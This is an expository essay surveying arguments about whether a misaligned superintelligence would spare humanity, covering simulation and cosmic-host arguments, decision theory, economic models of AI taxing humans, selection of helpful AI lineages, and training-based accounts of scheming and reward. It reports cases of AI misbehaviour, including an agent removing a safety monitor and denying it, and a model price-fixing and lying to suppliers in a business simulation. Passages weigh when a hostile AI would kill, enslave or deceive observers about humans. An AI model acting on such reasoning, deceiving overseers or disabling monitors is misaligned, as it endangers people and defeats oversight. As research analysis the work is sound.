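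An AI that wants to keep its options open using as few resources as possible needs far fewer than eight billion people. Turchin estimates that a small group could live in a base of several thousand tons or less, and that the stored information about humans would weigh only milligrams. He advises an AI that believes it must kill us to freeze or scan our brains first, so that it can bring us back. Option value is therefore a better argument for keeping a record of humanity than for keeping humanity alive. The argument also weakens as the AI learns whether humans are useful, and once it knows, it no longer has this reason to wait.

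Waiting may also be risky, since humans could use the time to resist or to build a rival. Turchin answers that an AI could protect itself without killing people, by becoming indestructible. Once it had its own infrastructure, human weapons would not threaten it. This is plausible for a mature superintelligence but much less so for a young one that people can still switch off. Turchin regards the young AI as the most dangerous kind.

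### Simulators, aliens and the cosmic host

An AI might also spare humans in case someone is watching it. Turchin recounts Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal for making this more likely. Humans would publicly promise that if they built a friendly superintelligence, they would have it simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

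Suppose an AI might be in a simulation that tests whether it spares humans. It would lose everything by failing the test and a millionth of its resources by sparing them. It should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is greater than about one in a million. But some simulators might prefer ruthless AIs. If the AI sees a 2 percent chance that it is being tested by simulators who punish killing and a 3 percent chance that it is being tested by simulators who punish mercy, then by the same calculation, it should kill them.

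This is a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. For every imagined judge, one can imagine another who rewards the opposite. Turchin replies that the cases aren't symmetrical, because killing is irreversible and an AI can make the risk of keeping humans as small as it likes. He also thinks the chance that we live in a simulation may be above one half. But even if the AI is probably in a simulation, it can infer little from that about what its simulators want. And if a ruthless tester switches it off for sparing humans, it can't correct that mistake either.

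The test must also matter to the AI's goal. An AI that wants real paperclips loses very few if someone shuts down a simulated copy of it, so it might act as though its world were real. The simulators would have to offer it something outside the simulation. But this argument doesn't require a long time horizon, because a simulator could reward or punish the AI within days of its decision.

A selfish AI might also spare humans because it expects to meet aliens, but only if it cares about a much more distant future. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed that some civilizations expand through space very quickly, and that we see none because they are rare and the light from their expansion hasn't reached us yet. In this model, a civilization from Earth might meet others within hundreds of millions of years. An AI that expected such a meeting might want a reputation for restraint,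 either to be trusted as a partner or to avoid punishment by an alien AI that still serves its own makers.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) calls such observers the "cosmic host", meaning the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could come about in several independent ways. For example, if the universe is infinite and roughly uniform, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.

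The host might have norms, as nations have rules of war, and could influence places it can't reach. Suppose a distant civilization can predict what an AI on Earth will do, and the AI cares about something that happens near that civilization. The civilization can make its own behavior depend on its prediction. If the AI knows this, it has a reason to act as the civilization would like, even though no signal ever passes between them. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognize such reasons and act on them.

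However, Bostrom doesn't argue that the norms would protect humans. He warns against caring only about the welfare of our own species, and thinks the host may care most about whether a new AI is cooperative and how easily its goals can be satisfied. He also describes a case in which the host would prefer us to fail at alignment. If most of its members came from such failures, and failed AIs usually ended up with the same goal, another failure would give them an ally. An optimist who relies on the host still has to show that its members care how an AI treats the species that made it.

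### What three decision theories recommend

An AI that can't communicate with distant agents might still think that its choice is connected with theirs. Decision theory, which studies how agents should choose, covers whether this should affect what the AI does. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two prisoners who serve two years each if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other four.

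Suppose each prisoner knows that the other is an exact copy who thinks in exactly the same way.

- *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. Whatever the copy does, informing takes a year off one's own sentence. Both inform, and both serve three years.
- *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news. Staying silent is strong evidence that the copy is staying silent too, so the prisoner expects two years instead of three and stays silent.
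- *Functional decision theory* recommends choosing as though one were setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs. Since the copy runs the same procedure, silence again leads to two years each.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree in this example, but they can disagree in others. An evidential agent considers any correlation between its act and a good outcome, while a functional agent considers the effects of its act and the agents that share its way of deciding.

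Suppose an AI would lose 1 unit of value by sparing humans and gain 10 by winning the trust of a powerful alien civilization. A causal agent counts that gain only if sparing humans could cause the trust. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the aliens will find out and reward it, the expected gain is 2, which exceeds the loss, so it spares us. If nobody can find out, it has no such reason to spare us, and it may also stop protecting us as soon as we are no longer useful.

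An evidential agent asks what sort of AI tends to gain that trust. If it thinks merciful AIs do so 30 percent of the time and others 10 percent, mercy is again worth 2. But the figures might be reversed. The agent could see destroying its makers as a sign that it is a ruthless, efficient maximizer, and therefore that its prospects are good.

A functional agent has the strongest reason to spare us if it expects many distant AIs to decide as it does and wants to live among trustworthy ones. It can then treat its decision to spare us as a decision for all of them to spare their makers. But an AI that doesn't care about its own makers gains nothing directly when another AI spares a different species. It benefits only if AIs that spare their makers also treat other AIs fairly, and they could all instead adopt a rule of cooperating with equals while taking from the weak.

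Research by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute shows that such a rule is possible, at least in simple models. In tournaments between programs that can read each other's code, a program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", which it exploits. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could reach similar agreements, but that humans couldn't join in because they can't read a superintelligence's mind.

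If AIs can inspect one another's minds, they also have less need to judge each other by how they treated their makers. One answer is that it is dangerous for an AI to open its mind to a stranger that may be stronger and more deceptive. Living, flourishing humans would be evidence the AI could show without exposing its own workings.

This answer conflicts with the argument that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources. If mercy takes only a millionth of them, a treacherous AI can show it as easily as an honest one, just as a billionaire can improve their reputation with a tiny donation. To distinguish itself from a treacherous AI, an honest one would have to give humans a much larger share, and the argument from small resource use would no longer apply. Distant observers would also have trouble checking how humans were doing. An AI might force people to look happy, or kill them and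 fabricate evidence of their well-being, and observers who expected this would ignore the signal.

Even defenders of this reasoning about makers present it as a possible reprieve for humanity that depends on many conditions, and they don't claim it is likely. The surviving humans might have a thriving civilization of their own or live at bare subsistence with no say in their future.

### Taxing humans or paying them in advance

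Economists have long studied how the weak survive alongside the strong, and Thompson applies their models to an AI that assigns no value to human welfare and wants zinc. In one model, a single AI rules over humans who can't escape or punish it. It can take everything they have, after which they produce very little, or take a smaller share each year and leave them a reason to keep working. Let S be what it gets from taking everything, s what it gets in each later year from the impoverished humans, T the yearly tax and δ its discount factor. It prefers to tax if

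δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, s = 1 and T = 4, the discount factor must be at least two thirds, so an AI that discounts at 0.9 per year would tax rather than plunder, without thinking about the distant future. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a program with backups has no natural lifespan. But such an AI may not plan far ahead if its goal ends with its current task.

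In Thompson's harshest model, the AI deals with humans only once, so it has no future income to protect. Humans first decide how much to produce, and because the AI would steal a large surplus, they produce only enough to live on. Since the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, it can take the little there is, ignore the humans and get its materials elsewhere, or pay now for zinc that humans promise to make later.

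Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery, the alternative source is worth 8 and the humans' meager stock is worth 1. Paying in advance is worth 10β, where β is the discount factor for the wait, so the AI pays if β is at least 0.8. In general, β must be at least the value of ignoring humans divided by the value of trading with them. The humans then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise seize what they have. A less patient AI leaves them alone to live at subsistence.

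Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. This follows from the models, but they assume that humans produce something the AI can't get more easily without them. Land, sunlight and human bodies already exist, even though future zinc may not exist yet. If robots could use the land better than humans do, a patient AI would have more reason to remove us than a short-sighted one, because it would give more weight to the extra future output.

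The advance-payment model also leaves out forced labor. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, education and medical care if this raised their output. This is a reason to expect some humans to survive, though as slaves.

### Why a superintelligence might break its promises

In Thompson's deal, the AI does its part first and has to trust humans to do theirs. Many people imagine the reverse bargain, in which we let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises in return to spend a fair share of the universe's resources on a future we would like. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would break this promise.

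They don't expect the AI to have a sense of honor. They suggest that humans keep promises partly because a good reputation was useful to our ancestors, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct to calculate when cheating would help. They see no reason for gradient descent to produce the same shortcut. Even among humans, honor often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans. And once the AI is a superintelligence, humans can't punish it for breaking its word.

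Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that is two months ahead of a reckless competitor, whose AI would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. Both sides might then badly want the deal, and the laboratory's AI might sincerely offer to bind itself. But the humans still could not tell whether it was lying, or mistaken about what it would want once it became far more intelligent. By then it might no longer feel bound by its promise, just as few adults feel bound by one they made at the age of four.

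Making a deal with an AI is like buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A seller who can see that you know nothing about cars has a reason to offer you the broken one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AIs would have an incentive to keep their word if humans could examine a young AI and work out how the resulting superintelligence would decide. They also accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if they were trained to talk like honorable people.

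This objection is strong against bargains that depend only on a promise. It is much weaker if the AI still benefits from keeping humans alive when the time comes to honor the promise, as in Thompson's tax model. The promise then adds little, because the AI would do the same without it.

### Helpful AI without foresight

Lo and Zhao return to Butler's idea without assuming that AI systems look ahead. They group AI systems that share a design and infrastructure into lineages, and ask which lineages grow over many cycles of training and deployment. In each cycle, a copy either uses part of its resources to help humans, leaving less for multiplying, or uses everything for itself. A copy doesn't need to plan, negotiate or know why it helps.

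Helping humans can benefit an AI's lineage because copies with the same design tend to fail together. After such a failure, humans repair some of the copies and favor those that have been helpful. If the AIs can't repair themselves and humans never repair a selfish copy, an entirely selfish lineage disappears at the first failure, however fast it grew before. An entirely helpful lineage survives but grows slowly in normal times, so the lineage that does best in the long run contains both selfish and helpful copies.

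Let p be the chance of a failure in each cycle and c the share of its resources that a helpful copy gives up. Let s be the probability that humans repair a helpful copy, while they repair a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Finally, let h be the AIs' ability to repair themselves divided by the humans' ability to repair them. If humans give no rewards except repairs, and s is more than one half, selection favors a helpful share of

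p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it is more than one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second grows when humans repair the wrong copies or when the AIs can manage without them. In Lo and Zhao's example, p is 0.02 and c is 0.10, which gives these results:

| How accurately humans choose (s) | AI self-repair compared with human repair (h) | Helpful share |
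|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Helpful behavior disappears once AIs can do about a fifth of the repairs that humans can do for them, even if humans always choose correctly. It also disappears if humans choose correctly less than about 86 percent of the time, even if the AIs depend on them completely. Butler was therefore right only under certain conditions. If a thriving human population benefits all lineages equally, selfish AIs get the benefit without contributing to it and outgrow the helpful ones.

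Both conditions may weaken over time. A growing number of AIs may have to share a limited supply of human repairs, and AI lineages can invest in repairing themselves. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it, so selection among humans favors those who leave it to others.

Even if the helpful share is above zero, it may still be too small for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of one case in which AIs could repair themselves, all from the same starting point. In 52 percent of the runs, helpful behavior rose far enough within ten human generations for lasting human growth. The difference between runs came from the timing of random failures. In their model, AIs that can't repair themselves never drive humans to extinction, because a shrinking human population leaves the AIs more exposed to the next failure.

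Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody knows the real values of the quantities involved. Unlike the other optimistic arguments, their model doesn't require the AIs to have foresight, because past failures have already removed many of the lineages that didn't help. Thompson's AI must foresee how humans will respond to theft, and an AI that worries about aliens must think about meetings hundreds of millions of years away. But selection acts slowly. In three simulated cases in which human control of AI had just ended, the AI population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to the behavior that the new conditions favored. Until then, much of its behavior still reflected the conditions under which humans had selected it.

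## The view that training history, not distant ends, explains behavior

Lo and Zhao explain helpful AI by the history of its lineage. Some researchers explain the behavior of all trained systems in a similar way, holding that a system does what its training strengthened. An ideal agent might conclude that it should take over the galaxy, or spare humanity to win the trust of aliens. On this view, neither conclusion affects a real machine unless training has produced something in it that reaches the conclusion and acts on it.

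Someone who holds this view can accept everything Bostrom says about ideal agents, including the premise Convergence. The disagreement is over whether Goals, Horizon, Reasoning and Action hold for the systems companies build.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The clearest support for this view comes from the way reinforcement learning changes a network. The basic method is the policy gradient. The network computes a score for each possible action, and the probability of an action is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the actions. The network picks an action at random with these probabilities, and a grader or the environment assigns it a reward. The method then changes the scores:

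- The score of the chosen action rises by learning rate × reward × (1 − p).
- The score of each other action falls by learning rate × reward × q.

Here p is the probability of the chosen action before the step, q is the probability of the other action, and the learning rate is a number engineers set to control step size.

Suppose a network chooses between two actions, each with a score of 0 and so a probability of 0.50. It takes the first action and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The probability of the first action is now e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. If the network takes the first action again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82. A reward of 2 on the first step would have doubled the changes in the scores and raised the probability to about 0.88, while a reward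 of 0 would have left it at 0.50.

In a language model, the scores depend on billions of shared parameters, so gradient descent changes those parameters to make the tokens of a rewarded answer more probable. Engineers usually also subtract the average reward for similar attempts from each answer's reward, so below-average answers become less likely.

The reward in this formula only multiplies the size of a change to the network's parameters, so the network doesn't have to represent the reward or want it. The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the episode ends. An episode is one round of training, from the first input to the final score. If a network learns from ten-minute programming problems, its score on each problem changes its parameters, and what the code might do next year isn't part of the calculation. The network could still come to care about next year, but only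 as a by-product of this training.

The formula also has no term for the reasons behind an action. Two networks might both report honestly that their code failed a test, one out of habit and the other because it has calculated that honesty will persuade engineers to deploy it, which will give it a chance to seize power in ten years. If both reports had the same probability and earned the same reward, the formula gives the same change in the scores, and gradient descent strengthens whichever produced the report, the habit or the scheme. We therefore can't tell from good behavior in training which network we have, and we need some further reason to expect habits rather than schemes.

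### Adaptations and maximizers

The idea that selection produces habits rather than maximizers comes from evolutionary psychology. Yudkowsky, now a leading pessimist, popularized it among AI researchers in 2007 with *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which credits the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and leads them to ice cream today. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving, but people carry out the adaptations they inherited, even when these no longer help them reproduce.

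Yudkowsky also compares an organism to a screwdriver. The designer of a Phillips screwdriver meant it to turn screws, but it won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Trying to predict modern diets by asking what would maximize reproduction is the same mistake as expecting the screwdriver to adapt.

However, an adaptation can include planning. In Yudkowsky's example, a taste for chocolate leads to a plan to get chocolate. He can therefore reject the idea that a trained AI will maximize its reward and still expect it to plan for strange goals of its own.

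### Turner on reward

Turner applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in 2022, when he argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. His power-seeking theorem had treated reward as the agent's goal, but he now described reward as something that strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions came before it.

Suppose you eat pizza with friends and enjoy it. The reward in your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if you had them. Similarly, someone might train a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's tendency to notice and pick up trash. When the robot later works out what the button does, none of its thoughts about the button have been rewarded, so it has no obvious reason to press it.

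One objection is that training selects networks that earn high reward, so it should eventually select one that wants reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, for example, networks that seek red objects score as well as networks that seek reward, so high scores alone can't determine which of these a network has learned to want.

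Turner had another reason to think the robot would leave the button alone. A robot that wanted trash put away would realize that pressing the button could gradually make it want to press buttons instead, and that it would then put away less trash. This is Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals. So in 2022 Turner disputed which goals training produces, but still expected a trained agent to reason about how to protect them.

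Turner now considers a model that pursues reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022. Unlike the robot, a language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so it may have thoughts about reward early on, and training may strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward-pursuing model spontaneously.

Turner distinguishes a model that cares about its score from one that cheats on its tasks. A model that copies the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it needn't care about the score. Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and the model almost never did so. But he acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behavior, so the experiment is only moderate evidence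 about what the model wanted.

### Value shards

If reward strengthens particular thoughts in particular situations, an agent might end up with many separate values. Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope called these values "shards". In their example, a baby drinks juice and likes it, which strengthens the baby's tendency to grab the juice pouch when it is in sight. Later rewards strengthen moving around to find the pouch, and eventually thinking about where it might be. The baby ends up with a value that becomes active when something reminds them of juice.

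A system made of shards may want different things in different situations, so it might have no single ranking of possible futures. This makes the premise Goals doubtful. To predict what the system will do, we would need to know which situations activate which shards. The theory still allows for planning. A child who thinks about where the juice might be is making a simple plan. How far ahead a shard looks depends on what training strengthened, so the theory gives no general reason to expect a short or a long horizon.

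### Characters learned from text

Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning, and a training-based explanation of their behavior has to include this stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, develop an idea in *The Persona Selection Model* that several writers had proposed since 2022. To predict a story or a forum discussion, a network has to model the people in it, including what they believe and want. Marks and colleagues argue that the network learns to simulate many characters this way, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

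On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Researchers have found that a model trained to insert security flaws into code that users request may also start saying that it wants to harm humans or take over the world. The two behaviors have little in common, except that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, training on the same answers doesn't have this effect, because writing insecure code is then a sign of helpfulness. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

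Measurements inside networks support the same explanation. In one model trained to misbehave, researchers found a pattern of activity they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misbehavior. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have drawn on a kind of character the network had already learned to represent.

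If the persona account is right, a forecaster should ask what sort of character the Assistant is. A conscientious professional cares about next year but doesn't normally plan to take control of galaxies. Training can also select a worse character. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its private reasoning with a mention of its secret goal, the text it generated next described the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in post-training would reward this goal, and think the model took it from familiar depictions of AI. A model could therefore express the goal of a far-sighted maximizer without having reached that goal by reasoning.

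Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behavior. The network might only simulate characters, much as an operating system runs programs, or it might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. Between these extremes, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, and so pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a goal to be easy to predict from post-training, because the switching mechanism would be simple and might not work in unfamiliar situations.

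The evidence is mixed. Outside a conversation, trained models mostly continue text the way base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. This is evidence against a hidden agent that is always pursuing a goal. But in another test, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. Researchers had the model continue the user's message, so it was predicting the result of the flip rather than speaking as the Assistant. It assigned a probability of 88 percent to the result that led to the dice problem and 1 percent to the other. The base model showed no such preference on average across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced the model's predictions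 even when it was continuing the user's text.

### What developers try to instill

If training determines behavior, a forecaster should also look at what developers train their models to do. OpenAI describes this in its Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

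Several passages in OpenAI's Model Spec address the reasoning that the pessimists and optimists attribute to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the spec, a model should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. It may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't privately decide what future society ought to choose. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when it sees signs of a simulation or test. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't need to consider who might be simulating it before deciding how to treat humans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that models shouldn't autonomously pursue even the goal of benefiting humanity.

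OpenAI is therefore trying to make the premise Action false. A model that follows the Spec could work out what would be best for the next million years and still leave the decision to people. Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz notes that it emphasizes character and virtue more than rules, and Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for an AI to be.

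A written specification affects a model only through training, just as an ideal agent's conclusions do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to teach its values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The incident shows that we can't predict a model's behavior just by reading its specification, though it doesn't show that the agent had a distant goal.

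### Training can produce planners

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential reply to the training view in 2019. They pointed out that a search for systems that perform well may find one that itself searches for good plans. That system's goal could differ from the one its engineers intended.

*Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates this with evolution. At first, natural selection produced simple behaviors, such as growing toward light. In more complex animals, it produced drives, and the animals worked out how to satisfy them. People inherit hunger, for example, but work out for themselves how to satisfy it, such as by opening the refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

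Small networks can learn to plan, at least in a simple game. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers hadn't given it a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues found that its internal activity represented the routes along which it would later push the boxes, and that changing these representations changed what it did. But a Sokoban plan extends only to the end of the puzzle, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that a network will pursue distant outcomes.

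### Goals that outlast the episode

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how a model could come to care about what happens after an episode ends. Suppose a model manages a shop for one week at a time and is rewarded for that week's sales. The goals "increase sales this week" and "increase sales" will often lead to the same actions. When they do, training doesn't favor the first goal over the second, and the model might learn the second because nothing in training taught it to stop caring about sales at the end of the week.

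Training can remove a long-term goal that conflicts with the reward. Suppose the reward counts only this week's sales. A discount brings in 10 units of sales this week and none later, while an advertisement brings in 8 this week and 20 later. A model whose goal is to maximize total sales will choose the advertisement. But if the average reward is 9, training will make the discount more likely and the advertisement less likely. Engineers could include many such choices in training to shorten a model's horizon.

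This correction might fail if the model understands how its training works. It could choose the discount to avoid being changed, then pursue its long-term goal after training ends. Carlsmith calls this kind of behavior scheming. He also considers whether training might favor a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would work hard for reward to protect it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for models that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them with ordinary methods.

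The scheming scenario requires the model to have a long-term goal and to understand its training before engineers have removed the goal. A model whose only goal concerned weekly sales would have no reason to scheme. The order in which a model acquires its goals and its understanding may therefore matter a great deal, and we can't predict that order from the formula for a single training step.

Models might also learn to want power without any long-term reasoning. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If graders reward a model for keeping access to a computer because access is usually useful, the model might come to value access even when it serves no further purpose. The model would then behave like Bostrom's agent, but out of habit,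 and engineers might be able to change that behavior by changing the rewards.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith's report also discussed an argument based on the number of possible goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming must want something close to what its developers intended. If there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers, training might seem likely to produce a schemer.

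In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at almost everything. Suppose a network learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to the new questions, only 11 get at least nine right, so if every set were equally likely, the network would score that well about 1 percent of the time. In practice, trained networks often do well on new questions because training favors some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a model has an inner goal separate from its behavior.

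Critics objected that networks do well on new questions partly because researchers spent years finding designs and training methods that work. Nobody has had as much practice at preventing scheming. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge, but his report had also offered a looser version of the argument, in which many kinds of schemers would do well in training and we know too little about what training favors to rule them out. One commenter accepted that the strict version fails and considered the looser one weak evidence.

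An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave some support to both sides. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end were both consistent with the training, and the agent learned the wrong goal. But this mistake became much rarer when they put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, so the number of goals that fit the training data was a poor guide to how hard the mistake would be to fix.

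In 2025, after the dispute over counting arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares still pointed to the many ways of performing well in training to explain why an AI might not want what its makers intended. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to a creationist one, in which someone counts the possible arrangements of a protein, notes that almost none of them work, and concludes that proteins couldn't have evolved. The comparison is fair to the extent that neither evolution nor gradient descent picks its results at random, but it doesn't show which goals gradient descent favors.

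On the persona account, AI systems are more likely to resemble the kinds of characters that appear in human writing, so Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers know how to recognize these traits and can look for them inside a model.

### Tasks that reward planning

The persona account may become less accurate as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Networks with random initial parameters have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without studying human games, so their skill can't have come from imitating a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals outside the Assistant persona, especially in settings unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They add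 that, in their experience, the persona account didn't become less accurate when developers greatly increased post-training during 2025.

Training on difficult tasks also rewards the Assistant for planning. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied to suppliers and others in negotiations to reduce its costs. It may have been playing a ruthless businessperson, or training on other tasks may have taught it to do whatever raises the score. Either way, it chose harmful means because they served its goal, much as an ideal agent would. But the researchers had given it that goal, and a model that plans well for the goals people give it may have no goal of its own that lasts beyond the task.

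## Does competence force a system to act like an expected-utility maximizer?

One argument for the premise Goals doesn't depend on how engineers train a system. Its proponents argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it values, and that a highly capable AI will avoid such losses, so its preferences will be consistent enough to treat it as an ideal agent. Omohundro gave an early version, and Yudkowsky developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). AI researchers usually call it the coherence argument.

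### From a money pump to a theorem

Suppose an agent prefers painting A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap a painting for one it prefers. It owns A. A dealer offers C, and the agent pays $1 to swap because it prefers C to A. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent now has its original painting and $3 less. If the dealer repeats this cycle a thousand times, the agent loses $3,000, even though it preferred each painting it received to the one it gave up.

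An agent that foresaw the whole series of offers might refuse the first one, so philosophers set a stricter standard. According to Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument must show that in some possible situation an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face.

A pump of this kind only counts against circular preferences. To reach expected utility, proponents add the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

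- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 percent chance of X to a 30 percent chance of Y when the other 70 percent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage between 0 and 100.

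An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For the chess robot, we could set a win at 1 and a loss at 0. If the robot likes a draw exactly as much as a 40 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of losing, a draw has utility 0.4. We can now predict choices we have never observed. An even chance of a win or a draw has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the robot will prefer it to a 65 percent chance of winning and a 35 percent chance of losing.

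The theorem does not involve dealers, fees or losses, so anyone making the coherence argument must also show that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and that capable AI systems will avoid every such loss.

### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the case for using expected-utility theory to predict AI behavior into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do. He rejects all three. By exploitation he means only a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

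The reason to expect AI to avoid exploitation is that developers and AI systems themselves will put great effort into making AI more competent, and market competition will add to the pressure. Bales replies that company boards also face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. The board's preferences are circular, like those of the owner of the paintings, but companies with such boards survive, presumably because rivals can seldom exploit these preferences or because voting has other advantages.

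Greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because a being that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms.

He also thinks complete consistency would benefit an AI less than it seems. A dealer can run a money pump only after learning the agent's preferences and obtaining the goods. In practice, people usually exploit others through superior knowledge, economic power or force. Consistent preferences don't protect an AI from a trader who understands the stock market better, so developers might gain more by teaching it about finance than by removing its last inconsistencies.

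Complete consistency also takes an enormous amount of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in more than a billion ways, and 300 can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI can reduce the computation by grouping similar possibilities or approximating the right answer. Bales accepts that AI systems might come close to maximizing expected utility in situations they often encounter, or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This expectation is reasonable but much narrower than the original claim, and the distant future is not a situation that any system often encounters.

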